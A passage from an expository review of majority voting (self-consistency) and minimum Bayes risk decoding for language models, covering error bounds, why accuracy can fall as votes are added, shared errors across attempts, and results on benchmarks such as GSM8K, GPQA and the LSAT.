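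Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give a sharper estimate. They treat voting as mode estimation, the statistical task of finding the most probable value of a distribution from samples. They call a question "aligned" for a model if the model's most common answer is correct, and "misaligned" if it is not. (This has nothing to do with whether the model has good goals.) If the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that x votes return something other than the most common answer is at most roughly

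exp(−x·(√p₁ − √p₂)²).

The exact bound has a correction that becomes negligible as x grows. Feng and colleagues call (√p₁ − √p₂)² the margin.

Without the correction, the formula gives these numbers of votes for a 95% chance of returning the most common answer:

| Most common answer | Runner-up | Margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.105 | 29 |
| 65% | 40% | 0.030 | 99 |
| 45% | 30% | 0.015 | 198 |
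| 31% | 30% | 0.00008 | about 37,000 |

The top two rows have the same lead of 25 percentage points, but the contest between 65% and 40% needs over three times as many votes. (The 40% would have to be 35% or less for the probabilities to add up to one, so that row is only an illustration of the formula.)

For 60% against 35%, which has the same lead and can actually occur, the formula gives 90 votes. The number differs because an attempt that gives neither of the top two answers leaves the lead between them unchanged. When the top two answers are rarer, their counts fluctuate less, so a lead of a given size shows after fewer votes.

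The formula also doesn't depend on how many different answers the model can produce. Earlier bounds did, which made them useless for questions where any whole number is a possible answer. Feng and colleagues avoid this dependence by treating the rarest answers as a single answer whose total probability is still below p₂. This merged answer gets at least as many votes as any of the answers in it, so a bound that holds for it also holds for them.

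To test the formula, Feng and colleagues drew 100 attempts per question from three open models, simulated votes by redrawing from those attempts, and measured how fast the errors disappeared. The measured rate followed the margin closely, with a correlation between 0.98 and 1.00 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.86 in the fourth. Errors disappeared about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the bound requires. Because the votes were redrawn from the same 100 attempts, the test confirms the arithmetic on realistic answer distributions but does not check whether those attempts identified the true mode. On very close questions, they often would not.

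The average over a whole benchmark approaches its limit much more slowly than the result on a typical question, for the same reason that coverage does. Each question's error falls exponentially, but questions with tiny margins take very long to settle. Feng and colleagues show that if the density of margins near zero is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the margin, the error remaining on aligned questions after x votes is proportional to 1/√x, so four times as many votes halve it. Several simple assumptions about how p₁ and p₂ vary between questions lead to such a density, and the distribution of the margins they measured looked similar.

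Voting needs fewer attempts overall when more of them go to questions where the count is close. Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, does this. To reach the same error as ordinary voting, it needed on average 6.8 times fewer attempts at temperature 0.8, and three to four times fewer at temperature 1. But they tested this only on aligned questions. On a misaligned question, a more efficient vote reaches the wrong answer with fewer attempts.

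A model can sometimes answer a misaligned question correctly, so Feng and colleagues go too far in saying that it is inherently incapable of doing so. In the example with one common error, the model gives the right answer in three of ten attempts, and a sound check could identify that answer.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if unlimited votes would give the right answer, and hard if they would give a wrong one. A model may still answer a hard question correctly in 40% of its samples. A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question, so extra votes raise accuracy on some and lower it on others. The paper shows that average accuracy can then rise at first and fall later as votes are added.

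In the simplest model, each question has two possible answers. A share α of the questions are easy, with a success rate p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with a success rate p₂ below one half. For example, 60% of the questions might be easy with p₁ = 0.85, and 40% hard with p₂ = 0.4.

| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
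| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.709 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.247 | 0.697 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.670 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

The first few votes correct most of the errors on easy questions. By seven votes, hardly any of those errors remain, but accuracy on the hard questions is still falling. At 21 votes, overall accuracy has fallen back to that of a single attempt, even though the system generates 21 times as many answers. In the limit, voting corrects the 9% of cases in which a single attempt would get an easy question wrong, but loses the 16% in which it would get a hard question right.

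Condorcet's formula for two extra votes shows when this happens. Going from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1 votes raises overall accuracy if the gain on easy questions exceeds the loss on hard ones:

α(2p₁ − 1)·[p₁(1 − p₁)]^m > (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)·[p₂(1 − p₂)]^m.

Both sides shrink as m grows. The side whose success rate is closer to one half shrinks more slowly, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half, so it eventually becomes the larger one. If p₁ + p₂ is above 1, the hard questions are closer to one half, and accuracy eventually falls. If the sum is below 1, accuracy eventually rises.

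Whether the curve starts by rising depends on the inequality at m = 1. It holds if α is above a threshold, B/(A + B), where A = p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1) and B = p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂). In the example, the threshold is 0.35. There are four cases:

| | α above the threshold | α below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ above 1 | rises, then falls | falls throughout |
| p₁ + p₂ below 1 | rises throughout | falls, then rises |

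If p₁ + p₂ is exactly 1, accuracy moves in the same direction throughout, upwards if more than half of the questions are easy.

The theorem in the preprint by Chen and colleagues pairs these conditions differently, and appears to be wrong. For instance, it requires α to be below the threshold for accuracy to rise and then fall. When p₁ + p₂ is above 1, p₁(1 − p₁) is smaller than p₂(1 − p₂) (0.1275 against 0.24 in the example), but the proof treats it as larger. The preprint's own simulations match the table above. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.1, where the threshold is about 0.45, accuracy rose throughout when 60% of the questions were easy, and fell before rising when 40% were.

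The mistake does not affect their formula for the best number of votes in the case where accuracy rises and then falls. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving for 2m gives

K* = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

In the example this is 2 × ln 5.25 / ln 1.88, or about 5.2, and the nearest odd number is five, as in the table. If the easy questions had a success rate of only 0.65, they would need more sampled answers to settle, and the best number would be about 30. Chen and colleagues compared the formula with simulated votes for 15 combinations of α, p₁ and p₂, and the formula predicted the best number every time.

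Using the formula on real questions is harder because it requires estimating α, p₁ and p₂ from questions with known answers. The number of votes it gives is also a compromise for the whole set. In the example, the best policy would be many votes on each easy question and a single attempt at each hard one, but the formula does not show which questions are easy.

With more than two types of question, accuracy can change direction more than once as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses every possible mixture of success rates for questions with two answers, and finds that for some mixtures accuracy changes direction infinitely often. Accuracy that falls after a few votes may therefore rise again with more.

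### The GPT-3.5 experiments

Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best models of 2024. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: 151 on high school physics from the MMLU benchmark; 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; 198 on graduate-level science from GPQA Diamond; and 500 based on factual claims from AVERITEC. They collected 400 answers to each question at temperature 0.1, then simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from those answers with replacement, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulations.

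On the physics questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. Chen and colleagues reported in conference slides that 53% of these questions were easy for GPT-3.5 and 47% were hard. By their definitions, accuracy with unlimited votes would therefore be 53%. Accuracy on AVERITEC also rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000.

In AVERITEC, the model has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to one claim 67% of the time, so voting made it more reliable. On another claim, it was right 34% of the time but gave one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always choose that wrong answer and do worse than a single attempt.

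Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-3.5 first reviewed each answer and labelled it correct or wrong. The vote counted only the answers labelled correct, unless there were none. This changes which questions are hard, because the winner is the most common answer among those that pass the review. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and passes 90% of the time, while a wrong answer has a probability of 0.45 and passes half the time. The right answer then leads by 0.27 to 0.225, so voting selects it. But a reviewer that tends to approve the common error leaves the problem as it was or makes it worse. Filtering did not remove the reversals in the experiments. Accuracy still rose and then fell on AVERITEC, and fell and then rose on the physics questions.

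These curves are now mostly of historical interest, and the low temperature probably made the attempts more alike than they would be in most uses of voting. But the explanation isn't specific to GPT-3.5. It applies whenever a model's most common answer is right on some questions and wrong on others, and average accuracy can hide many questions of both kinds. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that 64 votes lowered accuracy on more than half of the GPQA Diamond questions for two small models, even though average accuracy rose slightly.

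Multiple-choice tests may be especially prone to this. Feng and colleagues found that voting accuracy improved steadily on free-response questions but often changed direction on multiple-choice ones. They suggest that errors on free-response questions scatter over many answers, while errors on multiple-choice questions fall on only three or four, so a wrong answer more easily becomes the most common. This explanation fits the two examples with p = 0.3, but Feng and colleagues did not test it separately.

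### Independent attempts can share an error

One model's attempts at one problem are independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires, yet the votes that Bay and Yearick studied stopped improving. A lack of independence therefore does not explain these failures.

Voting averages out random differences between independent attempts, but it does not correct an error that the model is likely to make on every attempt. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and each toss is independent. A thousand tosses will almost certainly contain more heads than tails, so if tails is the right answer, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, and more tosses will not help.

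Attempts look correlated when the results for many questions are pooled. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that repeated calls are independent for a fixed question, but dependent across a set of questions because they share the question. In the example with 60% easy questions, a second attempt is right 74% of the time if the first was right and 52% if the first was wrong. The first attempt does not influence the second, but its result is evidence of whether the question is easy.

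Ignoring this leads to forecasts that are far too optimistic. The average success rate in that example is 0.67. Under Condorcet's theorem with p = 0.67, accuracy would be about 80% with five votes and approach 100% as the number of votes grows. The actual accuracy is 71% with five votes and approaches 60% as the number grows.

Philosophers have found the same difficulty with human juries. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead most of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considering only cases with the same evidence can restore independence, but then we can no longer assume that jurors are more often right than wrong, because some evidence is misleading. If jurors are more often competent than not across cases, in a sense the theorem makes precise, larger juries still do better on average. However, their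 accuracy approaches not certainty but the share of cases in which the evidence points to the right verdict, plus half the share in which it is neutral.

For a language model, the shared evidence includes the prompt and everything the model learned in training. This evidence is the same for every attempt, so a thousand attempts are like a thousand jurors who had the same education and heard the same witnesses. Changing the prompt or adding a different model can change the most common answer, but different models often make the same mistakes.

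## What happens when models vote on hard questions?

### The first gains from voting

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, the best language models still got many school arithmetic questions wrong. Wang's team gave the model eight worked examples with each question and took the most common answer from 40 chains of thought. They compared this with the model's single answer at temperature zero, then the usual way to run a model on such questions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

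| Model | Temperature zero | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

In one of the questions, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rides between them. At temperature zero, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains of reasoning reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely final answer, because many chains that are individually less likely can reach the same answer.

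Accuracy usually rose over the first few attempts and then levelled off, so Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 attempts rather than 40.

Voting did not help models that solved few or none of the problems. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four words after seeing examples with only two words. UL2-20B scored 0.0% with and without voting, and LaMDA-137B stayed at 8.2%. PaLM-540B, which already solved most of the problems without voting, rose from 65.8% to 70.8%.

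Wang and colleagues also found that on GSM8K, the winning answer was more often right when more of the attempts agreed with it. They suggested that low agreement could be a sign that a model can't answer a question correctly. Agreement has turned out to be a less reliable guide on harder questions.

### Where the vote levels off

Bay and Yearick measured a vote against coverage on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% by about 64 attempts and hardly moved between there and 256, while coverage went on rising to 88%. On the remaining 43% of the problems, the model had produced the right answer at least once and the vote returned something else. (Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.)

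The gain from 27% to 45% is still large for such a small model. More than half of the vote's successes were on problems with a success rate of one half or less, where the right answer won because the wrong answers were split among many alternatives. On a typical problem, the answers were about as spread out as 13 equally likely ones would be, so a right answer could win with a fairly small share of the votes.

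The gap between the vote and coverage is smaller for stronger models on easier problems. Bay and Yearick also analysed the GSM8K records that Brown and colleagues published. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one attempt was right 77% of the time, the vote levelled off at 87%, and coverage was 100%. For the 70B model, the figures were 93%, 97% and 100%.

Average voting accuracy in these records levels off with more samples but does not clearly fall, despite the title of Bay and Yearick's paper, *When More Sampling Hurts*. More sampling hurts on individual problems whose most common answer is wrong.

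### How many attempts does a benchmark score need?

Bay and Yearick also point out that more attempts at a problem give a better estimate of the model's success rate on that problem, but no information about problems outside the benchmark. Researchers who want to know a model's average success rate on competition problems in general soon gain more from adding problems than from adding attempts.

The calculation comes from survey sampling, where interviewing five people in one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers. Let s be the average success rate, and let ρ be the variance of p across problems divided by s(1 − s). If every problem has the same p, ρ is 0. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, ρ is 1. For estimating the average, n attempts at each problem are worth

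n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at separate problems. This can never exceed 1/ρ. In the records from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so even 10,000 attempts at a problem were worth only about two.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, s was 0.27 and ρ was 0.48. With one attempt at each of 128 problems, the standard error of the average is 3.9 percentage points. Making 10,000 attempts at each problem reduces it to 2.7 points. Doubling the number of problems to 256, still with one attempt at each, reduces it about as much, to 2.8 points.

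The limit applies only to conclusions about a wider class of problems. More attempts keep improving the estimate of the average on those 128 problems. The result of a vote depends on how the model's answers to one problem are distributed, so it isn't limited by ρ, which measures how much problems differ from each other.

### Most questions lose, but the average rises

Bahuguna counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, made 64 attempts at each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. A question counted as a "backfire" if a 64-vote majority had lower expected accuracy than a single attempt.

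Bahuguna preregistered the study, fixing the predictions before looking at the data that would test them. The hypotheses came from 47 of the questions. One was that voting would backfire on at least 33% of the other 151, and it backfired on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The table gives the results for all 198 questions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one attempt | 34.2% | 27.3% |
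| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because it can reduce accuracy slightly on many questions and increase it a lot on a few. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly 10% of the time, and on each of them gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. It answers two others correctly 60% of the time, always gets the ninth right and always gets the tenth wrong. With one attempt at each question, it scores 28% on average. A very large vote gets the first six wrong and the next three right, which raises the average to 30% even though accuracy falls on six of the ten questions.

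The backfire rates of 57% for Qwen and 66% for Llama mostly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. With enough votes, voting lowers accuracy on every question where the most common answer is wrong and the right one sometimes appears, and the vote was wrong 63% of the time for Qwen and 69% for Llama. The rates also count a fall from 2% to zero the same as a fall of 47 points. Average accuracy is more useful to someone who has to answer every question once and can't check the answers, and voting did slightly better on that measure.

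On the 151 test questions, Qwen scored 31.8% with one attempt and got the same score by voting over 64. Voting also makes asking again less useful, because when a large vote gives a wrong answer, a second one will nearly always give the same answer.

The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's backfire rate on all 198 questions runs from 49.5% to 63.6%, so voting probably hurts this model on most questions of this kind. Llama's results are weaker evidence for a different reason, which is that random guessing would score 25%. Both models had their highest backfire rates in chemistry, at 67% and 69%.

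### Trying to predict where voting will hurt

A system that could tell in advance which questions a vote would get wrong could use a single attempt on those and vote on the rest. To measure the potential gain, Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64. Accuracy was 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single attempt. These figures are too high because Bahuguna used the same attempts to choose the number of votes and to score the result. In a later version of the paper, Bahuguna put the realistic gain at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

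The first rule meant to achieve this without the answer key drew eight attempts and returned the most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 attempts. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always using 64 votes, but needed 37% and 29% fewer attempts.

The rule could hardly have scored higher, because it nearly always returns the model's most common answer. An answer that gets six of eight votes would nearly always win a vote of 64 too. To gain accuracy, the rule would have had to return a different answer when the most common one was wrong. A more direct test is to measure how often the winning answer was right at different levels of agreement.

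| Share of attempts that gave the winning answer | Qwen: winner right | Llama: winner right |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 34% of 56 questions | 30% of 79 questions |
| 50–75% | 28% of 83 questions | 33% of 84 questions |
| 75–100% | 53% of 59 questions | 29% of 35 questions |

High agreement among Qwen's sampled answers was some evidence that the answer was correct, but even then it was wrong nearly half of the time. High agreement was almost no evidence of correctness for Llama. Bahuguna found no explanation for this and left it as an open problem.

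The second rule stopped sampling after four attempts if their average entropy was low. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This rule didn't improve accuracy either. Qwen's chains of thought averaged 602 tokens, and only one of those was the answer, so the average entropy mostly measured how predictable the wording was.

Bahuguna then examined the probabilities of the answer token in new samples from Qwen. Even when an attempt disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter at least 780 million times the probability of the next-best letter. The chain of thought had apparently already determined the answer. Across the benchmark, correct attempts had a very large gap more often than incorrect ones (82% against 76%), but there was no detectable difference among attempts at the same question. The gap is therefore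 a weak sign of which questions are easy for the model, and gives no measurable help in deciding which attempt to trust.

Bahuguna has corrected the paper twice. In the first version, Bahuguna explained both failures by the fact that confidence does not track correctness, but withdrew this explanation in the second because the entropy rule had not measured confidence in the answer. In the third, Bahuguna withdrew three verdicts about a method for estimating the best number of votes from a few attempts, after rerunning the comparison with 20 random seeds and finding that the verdicts held for only 8, 14 and 14 of them. Three of the exploratory questions were also among the 151 test questions, which was a small leak. The main counts, 112 and 130 questions out of 198, did not change.

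### Reasoning models

Neither of these models had the long reasoning phase that most leading models now use before answering. Bahuguna tried to test three models that do reason this way, using a paid service. The service did not offer one of them, QwQ-32B, and the other two needed more tokens than the budget allowed. Qwen3.5-9B finished none of its answers within 4,096 tokens, and MiniMax-M2.7 finished 65% within 16,384. Scoring only the finished answers would have favoured the attempts that needed the least reasoning.

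Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used open models and allowed 32,768 tokens per attempt. The paper mainly compared Qwen3 with its reasoning phase on and off. The 8B and 32B models each made eight attempts at every problem in five benchmarks, in both modes.

Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. For the 8B model, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 38% to 51% on MATH-500. It rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it.

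Reasoning made errors more similar, which hurts voting, but it also made them much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, and from 47% to 34% for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond. This suggests that voting hurts reasoning models on fewer questions. It isn't a direct measurement, because the correct answer can win the vote with less than half of the attempts, and voting can't lower accuracy on a problem the model never gets right.

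On MATH-500, voting with eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and other models. It added 1.1 points for the reasoning models, which already scored about 95% to 96%, and 3.5 points for the others, which scored 84% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the rest.

Agreement was also a much better guide here than in Bahuguna's study. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a right answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one 92% of the time on MATH-500 and about 80% of the time on the other benchmarks. The lowest figure was 61%, for Gemma-3-12B, a weak model, on GPQA Diamond, where chance would give 50%.

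Bahuguna's models had no reasoning phase, so Althoubi's suggestion that reasoning concentrates errors can't explain why agreement failed for them. Another of Althoubi's calculations explains the failure better. If a model can answer some questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, a score of a means that it can answer a share (a − 0.25)/0.75 of all the questions. By this formula, more than half of Gemma's correct answers on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses, and no signal from the model itself could separate those from the rest. Llama-3-8B's score of 27.3% would mean that it could answer about 3% of the questions without guessing. When its answers agreed strongly on a question, it may mostly have been repeating the same guess.

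### Frontier models

There is little evidence on the strongest models, and most of it comes from questions they nearly always get right. In the largest direct comparison, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), every model answered 1,037 multiple-choice questions from ten past Law School Admission Tests, five times each. The table compares the vote among those five answers with the first of the five and with a separate run of one answer per question.

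| Model | Separate single run | First of five | Vote of five | Questions gained / lost by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 / 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 / 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 14 / 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 11 / 7 |
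| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 / 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 99 / 48 |

When Ku compares the vote with the first of five answers, GPT-5 gains 1.7 points. Ku calls the frontier models' gains too small to matter, but GPT-5 was wrong on only 2.7% of the questions, and voting corrected 18 of its 28 errors. Those first answers were unusually poor, though. In four other runs with different prompts or shuffled options, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, making about half as many errors. Compared with the separate single runs, voting added 1.7 points for QwQ-32B, 1.2 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and 0.2 or less for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The true benefit probably lies between the two comparisons.

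Voting helped the two small models at the bottom of the table more, but it also turned dozens of correct first answers into wrong ones.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, compared newer models on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Model | One answer | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
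| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain at five votes was statistically significant, and a result that strong would appear by chance in about one in five sets of eight comparisons. Mehta suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 overthinks when it has to produce several answers, but each attempt is generated independently, with no information about the others. The single-answer scores are also hard to believe, since PaLM-540B, a far weaker model than GPT-5.2, scored 74.4% on GSM8K with voting in 2022. Mehta cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and, when a program found no clearly marked answer, used the last number in the text. Voting may have partly corrected for those faults rather than for bad arithmetic.

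Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested whether frontier models repeat their errors. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company reports, along with three altered versions of each, such as a paraphrase or a new order of options. The models made 2,014 errors in 23,170 comparisons. In 60% of these errors, the answers were highly consistent across the versions. In about 47%, the model gave the same wrong answer all four times, so a vote over those answers would have returned the error.

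Four answers are too few to show that the right one never comes up, since a right answer with a 20% chance of appearing each time would be missing from all four about 41% of the time. Ordinary voting also repeats the same question rather than changing it. The closest match was a test that repeated the question with different instructions on how to reason, where about 70% of the highly consistent errors were identical across all the answers.

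Highly consistent answers were still more likely to be correct in this study. About 6% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of the others, based on the counts that Zhang and colleagues report. Most errors were in the consistent group because it contained nearly 90% of all answers. A company that trusts only consistent answers will therefore make fewer mistakes, but most of its remaining mistakes will look reliable.

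None of these studies sampled dozens of answers from a leading late-2026 model on questions it usually gets wrong. They show that voting has few errors left to correct on easy tests, but they don't show how often it would lower such a model's accuracy on hard ones.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy levels off early with modern models and sometimes falls with many samples, and it recommends saving voting for difficult problems. It attributes the falls to noise on problems that the models could already solve. This is unlikely, because when a model usually gets a problem right, more votes make the correct answer more likely to win. In Althoubi's tests, voting gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right. The falls more likely come from difficult problems with a common wrong answer, and the paper's recommendation would still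 apply voting to those problems.

The use of voting in mathematics contests has changed as models have improved. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) compares three AIMO contests, in which AI systems attempt 50 olympiad-style problems. The 2024 winner used 48 votes per problem and solved 29. The 2025 winner used 64 samples and a specially trained model, and solved 34. In 2026, Nitarach solved 42 with an off-the-shelf model and eight votes.

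## Does minimum Bayes risk get past the limit of voting?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) compares attempts by similarity instead of counting identical answers, so it can detect agreement that a vote misses, such as between two differently worded translations. But MBR still chooses by agreement, so it fails as voting does when most attempts share an error.

### Choosing by expected utility

Decision theory recommends the option with the highest average payoff over everything that might be true. In MBR the options are candidate answers. The payoff is a utility u(h, r), a number for how good candidate h would be if r were the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer, so MBR uses the model's own distribution in its place. The expected utility of h on problem x is

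U(h) = Σ p(r | x) · u(h, r),

where the sum runs over every reply r the model could write and p(r | x) is the probability of that reply. MBR returns the candidate with the highest U. The name comes from the same rule written in terms of loss: loss is negative utility, risk is expected loss, and the best candidate has the minimum risk.

The sum has far too many terms to compute. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes the approximation used in practice. A program draws n samples, computes each candidate's utility against every sample, and returns the candidate with the highest average utility. The candidates are usually the samples themselves.

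Minimum Bayes risk takes n² comparisons for n samples, while voting takes one pass through the answers. With 128 samples, that is 16,384 comparisons, and in translation each one may require running a neural network. Comparing only the 32 most promising candidates with all 128 samples cuts the number to 4,096.

The candidates and the samples used as evidence don't have to be the same. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain that the evidence should represent the model's whole distribution, including its less likely replies, but there is no reason to consider a poor text as a candidate. In one news summarisation experiment, they drew 30 samples from the unmodified distribution as evidence and 30 at temperature 0.5 as candidates. With a utility called BEER, this beat beam search, a standard method that looks for a highly probable text by extending several partial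 texts at once. Earlier researchers used the same data, model and utility but reused the evidence as candidates, and their MBR did worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think the choice of candidates probably explains the difference.

### From speech recognition to self-consistency

According to Bertsch and colleagues, researchers in parsing and speech recognition took up MBR in the 1990s, and Shankar Kumar and William Byrne applied it to statistical machine translation in 2004. It came back into use after Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in 2020 that the mode, the most probable translation, is a poor choice for neural systems.

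A sentence may have thousands of good translations, each with a tiny probability, so the mode of the distribution, the single most probable text, can be a bad one. Sakai and colleagues note that a more thorough search for the most probable text can return an empty output, a repeated phrase or a copy of the input. MBR avoids this because good translations resemble each other and so raise each other's average similarity scores, even though none of them is common.

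Self-consistency is the special case of minimum Bayes risk in which the utility is 1 if two attempts have the same final answer and 0 if they don't. The average utility of an attempt is then the share of attempts that gave its answer, so the candidate with the highest average is the winner of the vote. Bertsch and colleagues point out this equivalence, and add that requiring the whole text to match exactly amounts to choosing the most probable text. Other utilities smooth the distribution, because each sample also adds to the scores of similar samples. They compare this to kernel density estimation, a statistical method for finding where data points are concentrated.

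MBR therefore has the same kind of limit as voting. As the number of samples grows, the average utility of each candidate approaches U(h), and MBR converges on the candidate that is most central under the model's distribution. If that candidate is wrong, more samples only make MBR more likely to choose it.

### Different wordings and shared errors

Suppose ten attempts at a question contain six right answers, all worded differently, and four wrong ones with identical wording. Any two right answers have a similarity of 0.8, and a right answer and a wrong one have a similarity of 0.1. An exact-match vote returns the wrong answer, which gets four votes while each right answer gets one. In MBR, a right answer scores 1 against itself, 0.8 against each of the five other right answers and 0.1 against each of the four wrong ones, for an average of 0.54. The wrong answer averages (4 + 0.6)/10 = 0.46,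 so MBR returns a right answer.

| Right attempts | Wrong attempts | Average for a right answer | Average for the wrong answer | MBR returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.46 | right |
| 5 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.55 | wrong |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.73 | wrong |
| 1 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.91 | wrong |

In the second row, the wrong answer wins with only half of the attempts because its copies are worded identically and have a similarity of 1 to each other, while the right answers have a similarity of 0.8. With unlimited samples, the right answers in this example would need more than 56% of the attempts to win. A utility that recognised all the right answers as equivalent would lower this to 50%. No improvement in recognising equivalence would help in the third row, where seven attempts agree on a wrong answer, because MBR can correct for differences in wording but not for a shared error.

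The last row shows what happens to a lone correct answer. Bertsch and colleagues write that an output unlike the others may be much better or much worse than the consensus. MBR assigns it high risk either way, because it has no other information about quality.

An exception arises when the utility gives credit for being close. Suppose that of nine attempts to estimate a quantity, four give 10, one gives 12 and four give 14. If the loss is the distance between two estimates, the total loss is 16 for the answer 12 and 18 for either 10 or 14, so MBR returns 12, even though only one attempt gave it. If 12 is correct, MBR has picked the right answer, but only because it lies between two common wrong ones.

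*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) extends MBR to answers that were not sampled. Ordinary MBR over text can only choose the lowest-risk output among the samples, but when answers have a suitable structure, a program can calculate the best answer directly. If four attempts estimate 94, 97, 104 and 105, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is their mean, 100, which none of them gave. Combining answers in this way can produce a right answer when every sample is wrong, but only if the errors fall on both sides of the truth and the answers make sense when averaged, which proofs do not.

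### A guarantee that depends on the model

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove how fast MBR approaches the best possible choice. They assume a "human distribution" of the answers that people would give, and judge every candidate by its expected utility under that distribution. The regret is the difference between the best candidate's score and the score of the one MBR returns. For utilities between 0 and 1, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

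3·√(ln(1/δ)/n) + 36·√(d·ln d)/n + 2W.

Here n is the number of samples, and d is the length of the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human distribution and the model's. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move between texts to turn one distribution into the other. Similar texts are a short distance apart.

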